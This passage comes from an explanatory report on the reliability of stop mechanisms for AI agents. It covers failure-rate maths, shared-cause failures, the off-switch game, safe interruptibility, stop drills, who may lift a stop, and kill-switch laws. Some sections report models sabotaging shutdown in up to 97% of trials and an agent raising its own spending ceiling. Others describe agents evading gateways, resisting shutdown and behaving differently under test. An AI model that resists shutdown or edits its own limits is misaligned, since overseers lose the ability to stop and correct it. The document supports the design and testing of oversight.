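If the stop develops one hidden fault every ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. The average chance that the stop fails when needed is then 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% with yearly tests and 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4%, with monthly tests.

IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The ranges in the second column below come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), training slides by the 61508 Association, an industry group.

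| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | A test interval that falls in the range when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | Yearly (5%) |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Monthly (0.4%) |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Daily (0.014%) |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Every 12 hours (0.007%) |

An operator could not claim a level from this number alone, because estimating it is only one of the standard's requirements (*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, 2015).

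HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, also restricts the formula to stops that face at most one demand a year. The expected number of demands between tests should be far below one as well. If the ceiling has to stop one runaway a year, monthly tests are well inside the formula's range, but yearly tests are at its edge.

An operator whose ceiling trips every week is outside the range. With yearly tests, a runaway would nearly always expose a hidden fault before the next test did, so there would be about as many uncontrolled runaways as faults, or about 0.1 a year. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) discuss how the process industry manages stops that are needed often.

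Repair time adds to the risk if the agent keeps running. If the firm takes a month to fix a broken ceiling, the probability of failure rises by 0.1 × 1/12, or 0.8%, which is twice the contribution of hidden faults under monthly testing. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that repair time adds no risk if the equipment stays in a safe state during the repair. The invoice agent should therefore not run while its stop is broken.

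### Tests that check only part of the stop

A test reduces the risk only from the faults it can find. In an illustrative example from HSE, a valve fails 0.016 times a year, and staff can test it fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. Its average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4/2 = 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds the faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, cuts the probability to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would hardly improve on this, because the other faults contribute 1.4%.

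The same applies to ending each of the invoice agent's runs with the fallback's kill mechanism, because this leaves the trigger untested. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.1 faults a year affect the kill and 0.04 affect the trigger. With nightly tests of the kill and yearly tests of the trigger, the kill adds less than 0.01% to the chance that the fallback fails when needed, and the trigger adds 2%. Testing the trigger every month with a dummy agent cuts the total to about 0.2%, while testing the kill more often would make almost no difference.

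The 61508 Association calculates how often a complete system of three pressure sensors, a controller and two valves would fail to protect a plant. The first calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. A later one assumes that the yearly tests find only 90% of hidden sensor faults and 85% of hidden valve faults, and it adjusts the allowance for faults that sensors share. It gives one failure in 295 demands for the same equipment.

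The 85% comes from a list of the ways a valve can fail, each marked according to whether the test would reveal it. Closing the valve, for example, would reveal that it sticks but not that it leaks internally. An operator can make a similar list for an agent's stop. It might include a ceiling set to the wrong amount, a model account that the spending count leaves out, an expired key for the kill command, and a supervisor program that restarts the agent.

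### When one fault disables both layers

Adding a policy in front of the stop reduces how often the operator needs it. Suppose the invoice agent runs away ten times a year, the policy misses one of them, and the stop fails on 5% of demands. If the two layers fail independently, the firm has 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 uncontrolled runaways a year, or one every 20 years.

The layers may not fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables the policy and the fallback together, such as a crash of the machine that runs both. If one policy miss in five has a cause that also disables the fallback, the yearly figure becomes:

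**1 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24**

The firm now has an uncontrolled runaway about every four years. The next table compares two remedies, assuming that tests do not reduce the shared causes.

| Share of policy misses that also disable the stop | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 a year | 0.004 a year |
| One in fifty | 0.07 a year | 0.02 a year |
| One in five | 0.24 a year | 0.20 a year |

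Monthly testing helps very little when one miss in five has a shared cause. Separating the layers until only one miss in fifty has a shared cause helps much more, even with yearly tests.

Industrial engineers see the same pattern. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate how likely a group of three identical components is to fail if at least two must work. They assume that 10% of each component's hidden faults affect all three at once. These shared faults account for about 87% of the group's failure probability.

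For agents, the likely common causes are the things that both layers use:

| Shared part | How one event could disable both layers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | It runs out of memory, and the policy and the spending counter both hang | Run the counter on another machine |
| Network | A broken link blocks the policy's throttle and the stop's kill command | Have the gateway refuse calls when the heartbeat stops |
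| Credentials | An expired administrator key blocks every control command | Give each layer its own key, with a different expiry date |
| Logs | Entries arrive late, so the policy misses the loop and the ceiling misses the spending | Count calls at the gateway as they pass |
| Operators | One engineer misunderstands the units and sets both limits too high | Have a second person check the fixed limit |
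| Model | One planted instruction misleads the model that judges for both layers | Keep models out of the fixed stop |

Layers that share nothing can still fail on the same runaways, because some runaways are harder to catch. A slow leak of documents, for example, might get past both a loop detector and a spending ceiling. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments in which separately designed programs did not fail independently. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 demands, we therefore can't conclude that both will fail on the same demand only once in a million.

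Littlewood and Rushby offer another calculation for systems whose second layer is very simple. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the plant's engineers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone could plausibly argue that it has no design faults.

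For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability that it contains any design fault that could make it fail. If pA is the chance that the complex system fails on a demand and pB is the chance that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that both fail is at most:

**pA × pB**

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the stop has a design fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. A difficult demand makes the policy more likely to fail but can't add a fault to the stop. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a stop with a design fault fails every time the policy does.

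If the invoice agent's policy misses 10% of runaways and there is a 5% chance that the ceiling has a design fault, both fail on at most 0.5% of runaways. With ten runaways a year, that is again 0.05 joint failures a year. This bound does not require the layers' failures to be independent, but it leaves out failures caused by crashed machines and expired keys. The 5% is also a judgement about the code, and doubts about the two layers tend to be correlated. For example, an engineer who misunderstood the provider's billing when writing the policy has probably made the same mistake in the ceiling. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

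### Where an operator could get the numbers

The figures used here for faults, runaways, misses and shared causes are illustrative. None of the studies of agent stops described earlier measured how often a stop fails in real use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a survey of the controls that AI companies were building in September 2026, doesn't give a failure rate either.

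Axios reports that Anthropic ran ten trials of its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only 8 every time. Ordinary loops are probably easier to detect than designed attacks. But if the invoice agent's policy missed five runaways in ten, the firm would have 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 uncontrolled runaways a year even with independent layers.

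*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. In most of the incidents where an agentic system was involved and a stop was possible but absent, the technical means to stop the system were missing. These results concern missing stops, so they can't show how often an installed stop fails.

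An operator's own test records are more relevant, but they build up slowly. At 0.1 faults a year, a single stop would pass nine or ten yearly tests on average before failing one. A firm with 100 stops of the same design would find about ten broken ones a year and could soon make a rough estimate of λ. Staff would have to record every failed test, including faults they fixed on the spot. Until an operator has these records, the formulas are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

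### When the agent causes the failure

IEC 61508's failure probability covers random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software does not wear out, but updates and configuration changes sometimes break it. If they do so at a fairly steady rate, a constant λ is a workable approximation.

The approximation fails when the agent's behavior determines whether the stop works. A hijacked agent might disable the spending counter just before making payments. The stop would then fail when the operator needed it, even though it had passed every earlier test. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that experiments already give some support to the idea that advanced AI may resist shutdown.

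The main protection is to put the stop where the agent can't reach it. Researchers have also studied whether designers could remove the agent's reason for interfering with it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to benefit a human but isn't sure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to the human, and it has three options:

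- It can act at once and bypass the human, which produces U.
- It can switch itself off, which produces 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

A human who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore produces U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human's decision, the robot can only choose the option with the better average. The value of deferring is the difference:

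**E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

For example, the invoice agent estimates that paying a bill has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the firm and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for the clerk is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the clerk blocks a bad payment. Deferring therefore adds 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

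The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the agent is certain that the payment is worth +10. If the clerk wrongly blocks 10% of good payments, deferring is worth only 9 on average, so the agent does better by paying at once. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

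The next table assumes that the clerk makes the wrong choice equally often with good and bad payments.

| Agent's confidence that the payment is good | Value of paying at once | Value of deferring to a clerk who makes no mistakes | Clerk's error rate above which the agent does better by not deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A more confident agent tolerates fewer human mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed the off-switch game under particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any such assumptions.

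The robot has reason to defer only if the human's decision carries information about whether the action is good. If the switch-off came at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. A $30 ceiling is not random, but it responds to spending, not to whether the next invoice is worth paying, so even an agent that reasoned as the game describes would have little reason to preserve it. A developer also cannot verify that a language model has the robot's goal or its uncertainty, so the fixed stop has to work without the agent's consent.

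### Learning from interruptions

An agent might also learn to avoid a stop because interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considered the outdoor work more important. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

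Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. In their design, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choices with a preset behavior, such as standing still, so that the interruption doesn't look like part of the task.

The agent's learning method also matters. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings plus the value of the step that follows:

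- Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes.

An interruption forces the agent's next action, which distorts Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so they can't assume that a language model is safely interruptible.

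The proof assumes a correct reward function and an agent that keeps trying every action. For the agent to explore enough, some interruptions must fail at first, with the chance of success rising towards 100%. A fixed stop that deliberately ignored some trips would be unacceptable for an agent that can make payments.

Many office agents don't learn while they work, so triggering the stop tonight won't change how the model behaves tomorrow. The problem could arise later if a developer trains a new model on records in which stopped runs received low scores. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving out the records of stopped runs is also likely to bias the agent, so doing that is not a reliable remedy.

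### Making shutdown the agent's goal

Conitzer discusses the more unusual idea of making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. The designer makes the off button hard to reach, so an AI of the expected ability can't press it and does its work instead.

The AI runs in a weak inner sandbox, inside an outer sandbox that is as strong as possible. The button is between them. The designer tries to ensure that any worrying ability also gives the AI a quick way to the button. For example, a public website could shut the AI down as soon as the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then reach its primary goal immediately and would have no reason to do anything else there.

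Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

If developers had created a dangerous AI, they would first have tested a weaker one that could reach the button. The weaker AI would have pressed it, and the developers would have stopped there. This contradicts the assumption that they created a dangerous AI.

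Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, which would defeat its purpose. The AI might postpone shutdown to finish its secondary task, or make large changes in the world to ensure its shutdown succeeds. A firm might come to depend on an AI that one day finds the button. An invoice agent with this goal might waste time trying to trip its own ceiling, though Conitzer thinks designers could make it worthwhile for an AI to give up after a short while. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that technical strategies for solving the problem sometimes have a high "safety tax", meaning they make the AI less useful.

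Operators can use one part of the proposal without changing the agent's goals. Conitzer describes the design as a kind of tripwire, a mechanism that reacts to a dangerous action. The invoice agent's operator could store a fake bank password that no legitimate task requires and set the fixed stop to trigger whenever anyone uses it. An agent that recognised the decoy could avoid it, so a decoy can supplement the other limits but not replace them.

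### Stop drills

Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations run a stand-down drill before giving agents access to their systems. In the drill, they tell an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. Agents that work together need to do the drill together, because tests of single agents would miss the kind of cooperation that occurred in the Hugging Face incident.

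For a fixed stop, the drill should begin by creating the condition that trips the stop, so that it tests the trigger as well as the kill. The operator can use a copy of the real system with a dummy bank and a dummy mail server that record every request. The time to standstill runs from when the trip condition becomes true until the agents' last request reaches either one. The agents' own logs may end too early to measure this, since a tool can keep working after the harness has stopped.

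| Drill | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | The machine is as busy as on the worst night of the year, and the database is slow | Standstill within the delay that the trip point allows for |
| Group of agents | Twenty agents loop at once and start child agents | All of them stop, none restarts, and total spending stays under the ceiling |
| Failed policy | The operator crashes the policy, then in another drill makes it hang | The fixed stop trips anyway |
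| False report | The policy reports that it has slowed the agent, but the agent continues at full speed | The fixed stop trips anyway |
| Lost network | The operator cuts the link between the policy and the gateway | The gateway refuses new calls within 30 seconds |
| Uncooperative agent | A script ignores messages, starts background programs and tries every known route around the gateway | No forbidden request reaches the dummy services |
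| Healthy agent | The agent processes a legitimate year-end batch | The stop does not trip |

The operator should write down the pass criteria before the first drill and apply them to the slowest result. In the earlier example with a $500 ceiling, twenty agents had 45 seconds to stop after a trip at $350. If one drill takes 60 seconds, the agents spend another $200 and reach $550, so that drill fails even if the average across all drills was 40 seconds.

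Some drills should combine faults, since a heavily loaded machine is also more likely to lose its connection or its policy. If the stop depends on people, some drills should include them too. Perez recounts how a man became trapped in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. An operator who relies on someone to answer an alert should send unannounced test alerts, including at night, and count every late or missed response as a failure.

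### How many clean drills are enough

One successful drill shows that the stop can work, but it is weak evidence that the stop nearly always works. If the stop has a probability p of failing in each drill, the chance of n successful drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, the chance of 300 successful drills in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An operator who sees 300 successful drills and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

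Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for complications they have not yet seen. For more than 30 cases without an event, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

**highest plausible rate = 3/n**

| Clean drills in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
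| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Munirathinam's harness check, which stopped all 120 runs, is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%.

If one of 300 drills fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The operator will usually fix the fault rather than accept that rate, but must then restart the count because the earlier drills tested a different version of the stop.

The drills also have to be independent and varied. Repeating one loop on one idle machine 300 times gives little information about how often the stop fails on a busy night or with a group of agents. If the operator runs 50 drills in each of six conditions, the 1% limit applies to that mixture of conditions, and the limit for any single condition is 6%.

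Automation makes it practical to run this many drills, since 300 drills at two minutes each take ten hours. Drills that involve people are much harder to repeat. Even if the person on call answers all 12 monthly test alerts in a year, an exact calculation still allows a failure rate of up to 22%. This is a good reason to kill the agent automatically when nobody answers.

Three hundred clean drills in one day are evidence of how reliably the stop works as configured that day, but not of whether an update will disconnect it next month, which is the risk that λT/2 describes. An operator could run the full batch before first use and after every major change, then run one short test each night to catch later failures.

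Drills with a scripted agent, however many the stop passes, can't show how often it would fail against an agent that looks for ways around it. The scripted agent tries only the routes its author thought of, and a capable model may find another or behave differently when it recognises a test. The operator can also ask skilled people to attack the stop. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Such an attack can find faults for the operator to fix, but it can't show how many remain.

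## Deciding who may change, trigger and lift a stop

Somebody has to be able to edit an agent's policy, change its fixed limit, trigger a stop and restart the agent afterwards. An operator should avoid giving all four powers to one person. The agent should hold none of them, though it can ask a person to use one.

| Power | Who should hold it | If the agent holds it | If one operator holds it alone |
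|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the policy | The team that runs the agent, with a second person reviewing each change | It can exempt itself from any rule | A typing error can take effect before anyone sees it |
| Change the fixed limit | Someone outside that team, such as the finance manager | The limit no longer limits it | The person under pressure to finish the work can remove the limit |
| Trigger a stop | Anyone on duty who sees a problem, as well as the automatic conditions | A hijacker can use it to interrupt the firm's work | Nobody can stop the agent while that person is asleep |
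| Restart the agent | A named person who is not responsible for finishing the work | It can end its own stop | The agent may run again before anyone has found the cause |

An engineer who can both raise the invoice agent's $30 ceiling and restart the agent can turn a $30 loss into a $300 one overnight without a colleague knowing. Letting one person both trigger a stop and edit the policy does much less harm. A firm with only one engineer can't divide the powers between people, but it can use a separate account for each power and notify the owner of every change.

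### An agent that can change its own limits

Suppose the invoice agent can write to the settings file that holds both its error threshold and its $30 ceiling. Someone tells it to fix whatever is holding up the invoices, so it raises the ceiling to $3,000. The agent may have been trying to help, but it has defeated both layers with one edit. Keeping the policy and the fallback in separate code doesn't prevent this if both read their limits from a file that the agent controls.

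Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a risk-management guide for AI agents from the University of California, Berkeley. The guide recommends automatic shutdowns and safeguards against agents that circumvent them. The commentary objects that the guide doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would keep working against an agent that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its goal. The guide itself cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown 79 times out of 100.

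Instructing an agent to allow shutdown is weak protection. Perez describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which ranks above a user's message. The tests were contrived, and the models are no longer the newest. On a benchmark of more realistic, harmless tasks, the rate was about 16%, which is still far too high for an agent that can edit its own limits.

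The Stanford commentary also warns that agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate work in ways that nobody specified at deployment. Permissions that an operator checked in March may have changed by June. The commentary therefore recommends checking each action against the approved limits as the agent works. It promotes its author's catalogue of controls and reports no tests of them, but its advice is consistent with the case for complete mediation.

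An agent may also be able to change its limits indirectly, by merging code that changes the ceiling in the gateway or by persuading another agent with administrator rights to change it.

### Resetting the baseline

Some stops compare an agent's behavior with a baseline, a record of what is normal. Suppose the invoice agent's baseline is 40 payments a night, and a stop trips when the agent exceeds the baseline by more than 20%. If the baseline is fixed, the agent can't make more than 48 payments a night without tripping the stop. If the agent may reset the baseline to the previous night's figure, it can make 19% more payments each night without tripping the stop, and after ten nights it is making about 228.

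Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, rules this out by forbidding the running system to change its own baseline. The design works as follows:

1. The system halts when its measure of drift from the baseline passes a limit. If the measure soon falls back, a recovery routine can resume the work.
2. If the measure stays high for a set period, the halt becomes persistent and the system may not lift it. It assembles a record of the evidence, including the drift, the time, the cause, a unique number, and digital fingerprints of the baseline and the activity log.
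3. A registered person chooses to resume the work within a stated scope, to refuse permanently, or to recalibrate. Only a decision to recalibrate can change the baseline.
4. The person signs the evidence and the decision together, using a private key that the system does not have.
5. A checker confirms that the signature is valid, that the signer is registered and still authorised, and that the approval is recent and unused.

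Changing the list of registered people also requires a signed decision, so the agent can't add itself.

The check for reuse was necessary. When Fernandez submitted one signed approval 1,000 times, the checker accepted all 1,000 copies if it tested only the approval's age, but only one if it also tested the unique number. With the age test alone, an agent that tripped again within five minutes could have reused the approval for its previous restart.

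Fernandez also ran a simulation with a mock model, which produced 3,812 halts. The recovery routine resolved 2,012 and signed decisions resolved the other 1,800. A program made the signed decisions by comparing the drift with preset thresholds, and under the default settings it chose to resume all 1,800 times. With lower thresholds, it resumed 1,037 times, refused 727 times and recalibrated 36 times. The simulation therefore shows that every halt ended in a recovery or a valid signature, but it doesn't show whether the signed decisions were good.

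Fernandez calls the design an accountability mechanism rather than access control, because someone with a valid key can still sign a harmful decision. The signature reveals any later change to the evidence, but the system that halted wrote that evidence itself, so a reviewer should compare it with counts from a gateway that the agent cannot alter.

### Whether anyone may raise the limit

If nobody can raise a limit, a hijacker can't get it raised by deceiving someone or stealing a password. But the firm can't raise it for legitimate reasons either. If the firm buys a competitor and the number of invoices doubles, a legitimate year-end run might cost $50, and the $30 limit would leave suppliers unpaid. Staff might then start a second agent with its own $30 limit, or move the work to a machine with no limit.

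Changing the model is another legitimate reason to adjust a limit. In Fernandez's tests of six models, one passed the drift limit after 151 steps and another after 264, while the largest did not reach it in 500. Fernandez concludes that operators have to measure how soon a model reaches the limit for each deployment.

An override solves these problems, but staff can forget to end it. Under the earlier assumptions, a ceiling that the operator tests every month fails on about 0.4% of demands. If staff raise it for one busy night and forget to lower it for a week, the agent runs without its normal ceiling on 7 of the year's 365 nights, or about 1.9%. The forgotten override is then almost five times as likely as a hidden fault to leave the firm unprotected.

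There are three common ways to control such a change:

| Method | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One mistaken, dishonest or hijacked account | The second person approves without looking, or nobody can reach them |
| Time-limited override | A change that staff forget to reverse | Staff renew it every night, or it expires in the middle of a task |
| Change that needs redeployment | Hasty changes, if each new version goes through review and testing | It takes too long in an emergency, or the new version reaches only some machines |

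A two-person rule does not have to depend on two particular people. Suppose each approver has an 80% chance of answering at night, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough people answer | Keys that an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 2 |

A rule that requires two of five signers is almost as easy to satisfy as one that requires one of three, and a single stolen key is not enough to pass it. However, it gives an attacker ten possible pairs to target instead of three. Fernandez tested a rule of this kind by trying 2,000 times to get a decision through with one valid key, either by forging a second signature or by counting the same signer twice. Every attempt failed, but the test could not measure how often a tired colleague would approve a bad request.

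A time limit on an override is useful because the stop returns without anyone having to remember to restore it. Perez proposes that government orders to interrupt AI activity should lapse after a short period unless the authority shows that they are still necessary. That is a sensible check on a government's power over a company, but an operator's stop on its own agent should stay in place until somebody lifts it, because the agent could resume if the stop expired.

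Redeployment suits permanent changes, but it protects the limit only if the agent cannot deploy software. The operator should also check the limit on every machine afterwards, to avoid Knight Capital's mistake.

These methods work well together. The invoice agent's ceiling could stay at $30 unless the firm redeploys the gateway, though in an emergency two of five people could raise it to $60 until morning. A separate limit at the model provider could cap spending at $100. Neither the agent nor its policy could then change the ceiling, but the firm could, and a wrongly approved override could cost at most another $30 a night.

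### Conditions for a restart

Aviation has a well-developed procedure for lifting a stop. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had found the cause. Perez notes that the order set no return date. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The return depended on removing the danger and did not have to wait for the accident investigation to finish.

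An agent's operator can use similar conditions:

- Staff have dealt with whatever the last run left behind, such as payments that the bank still holds.
- They have fixed the cause or, if they can't find it, removed the access that made the harm possible.
- The stop has passed a new test with a dummy agent.
- Every temporary override has ended.
- A named person has signed the restart and recorded the reason.

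The agent can also return in stages, first with permission only to read invoices and later with permission to pay them. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a filter to block the weakness the government had identified before restoring access in stages. No law required Anthropic to follow that sequence.

The stop also has to hold until someone decides to lift it. Perez describes the freight train that crashed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. The driver had parked it on a slope, held partly by air brakes that needed the locomotive running to keep their pressure. Firefighters attending an engine fire shut the locomotive down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A frozen agent can also restart by accident, for example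 after a technician reboots the server. Another machine should therefore hold the record that the agent must stay stopped, and the launcher should not start the agent if it can't read that record.

### When the person present can't or doesn't act

Perez gives the example of an AI agent that lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account. The child can see the danger but has no permission to stop the agent. An office may have the same problem if a night clerk notices strange payments but only an administrator can halt the agent.

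The safer a sudden stop is, the more people can be allowed to trigger it. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but abruptly shutting down an oil refinery can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. An agent that is moving a live database needs the same arrangement. For the invoice agent, any employee could freeze payments, while a trained operator decides whether to kill the agent.

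Even if many people are allowed to stop an agent, the system must check the identity of anyone who tries to. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Putting the freeze button behind the normal staff login would prevent this without slowing the clerk much.

People often fail to act even when they have full authority. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Publicity may help. After the fatal escalator accident in Massachusetts in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign about the stop buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. That is only one case, but reminding staff where the freeze button is takes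 little effort.

The person who triggers a stop also needs to know that it has worked. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed down onto the track. An operator's freeze button should confirm within seconds that the gateway has received the command.

Perez's incident records suggest that missing authority and failure to act are both common. In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, one was available but nobody used it. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use or require them. The figure of 506 depends heavily on the decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Incidents involving autonomous agents were an exception, with the technical means missing in 30 cases and the authority in only 5.

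IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may stop an agent inside purchased software. The contract should specify who may stop the agent and who may restart it.

### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system in operation.

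Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. An explanatory passage in the Act also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which is close to a fixed fallback. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Act doesn't define a safe state or say who may restart the system. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. An agent that only processes invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

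In the United States, a House bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Such incidents include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

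A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, and Congress had not passed it by early October. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button".

| Law or bill | What it requires | Capability, test or result | Status in early October 2026 |
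|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A way for a person to stop a high-risk system | Capability | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Suspension of a system that may present a risk | Result | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The means to stop large models, and their use when the government orders it | Capability, then result | Bill |
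| Senate bill | An "emergency button" | Capability | Bill |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents | None of these | In force |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Shutdown at a government agency's request to prevent imminent harm, unless there is good cause to refuse | Result | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Repair, suspension or recall after a serious incident | Result | In force since March 2026 |

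A capability is the easiest of the three to demonstrate but offers the least assurance. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require stop drills, so a company could install a button that complies but fails when it is needed. A duty to suspend a system demands more, but it usually applies only after somebody has recognised the danger. Operators who need to know how reliably their stop works will have to set their own standard and test against it.
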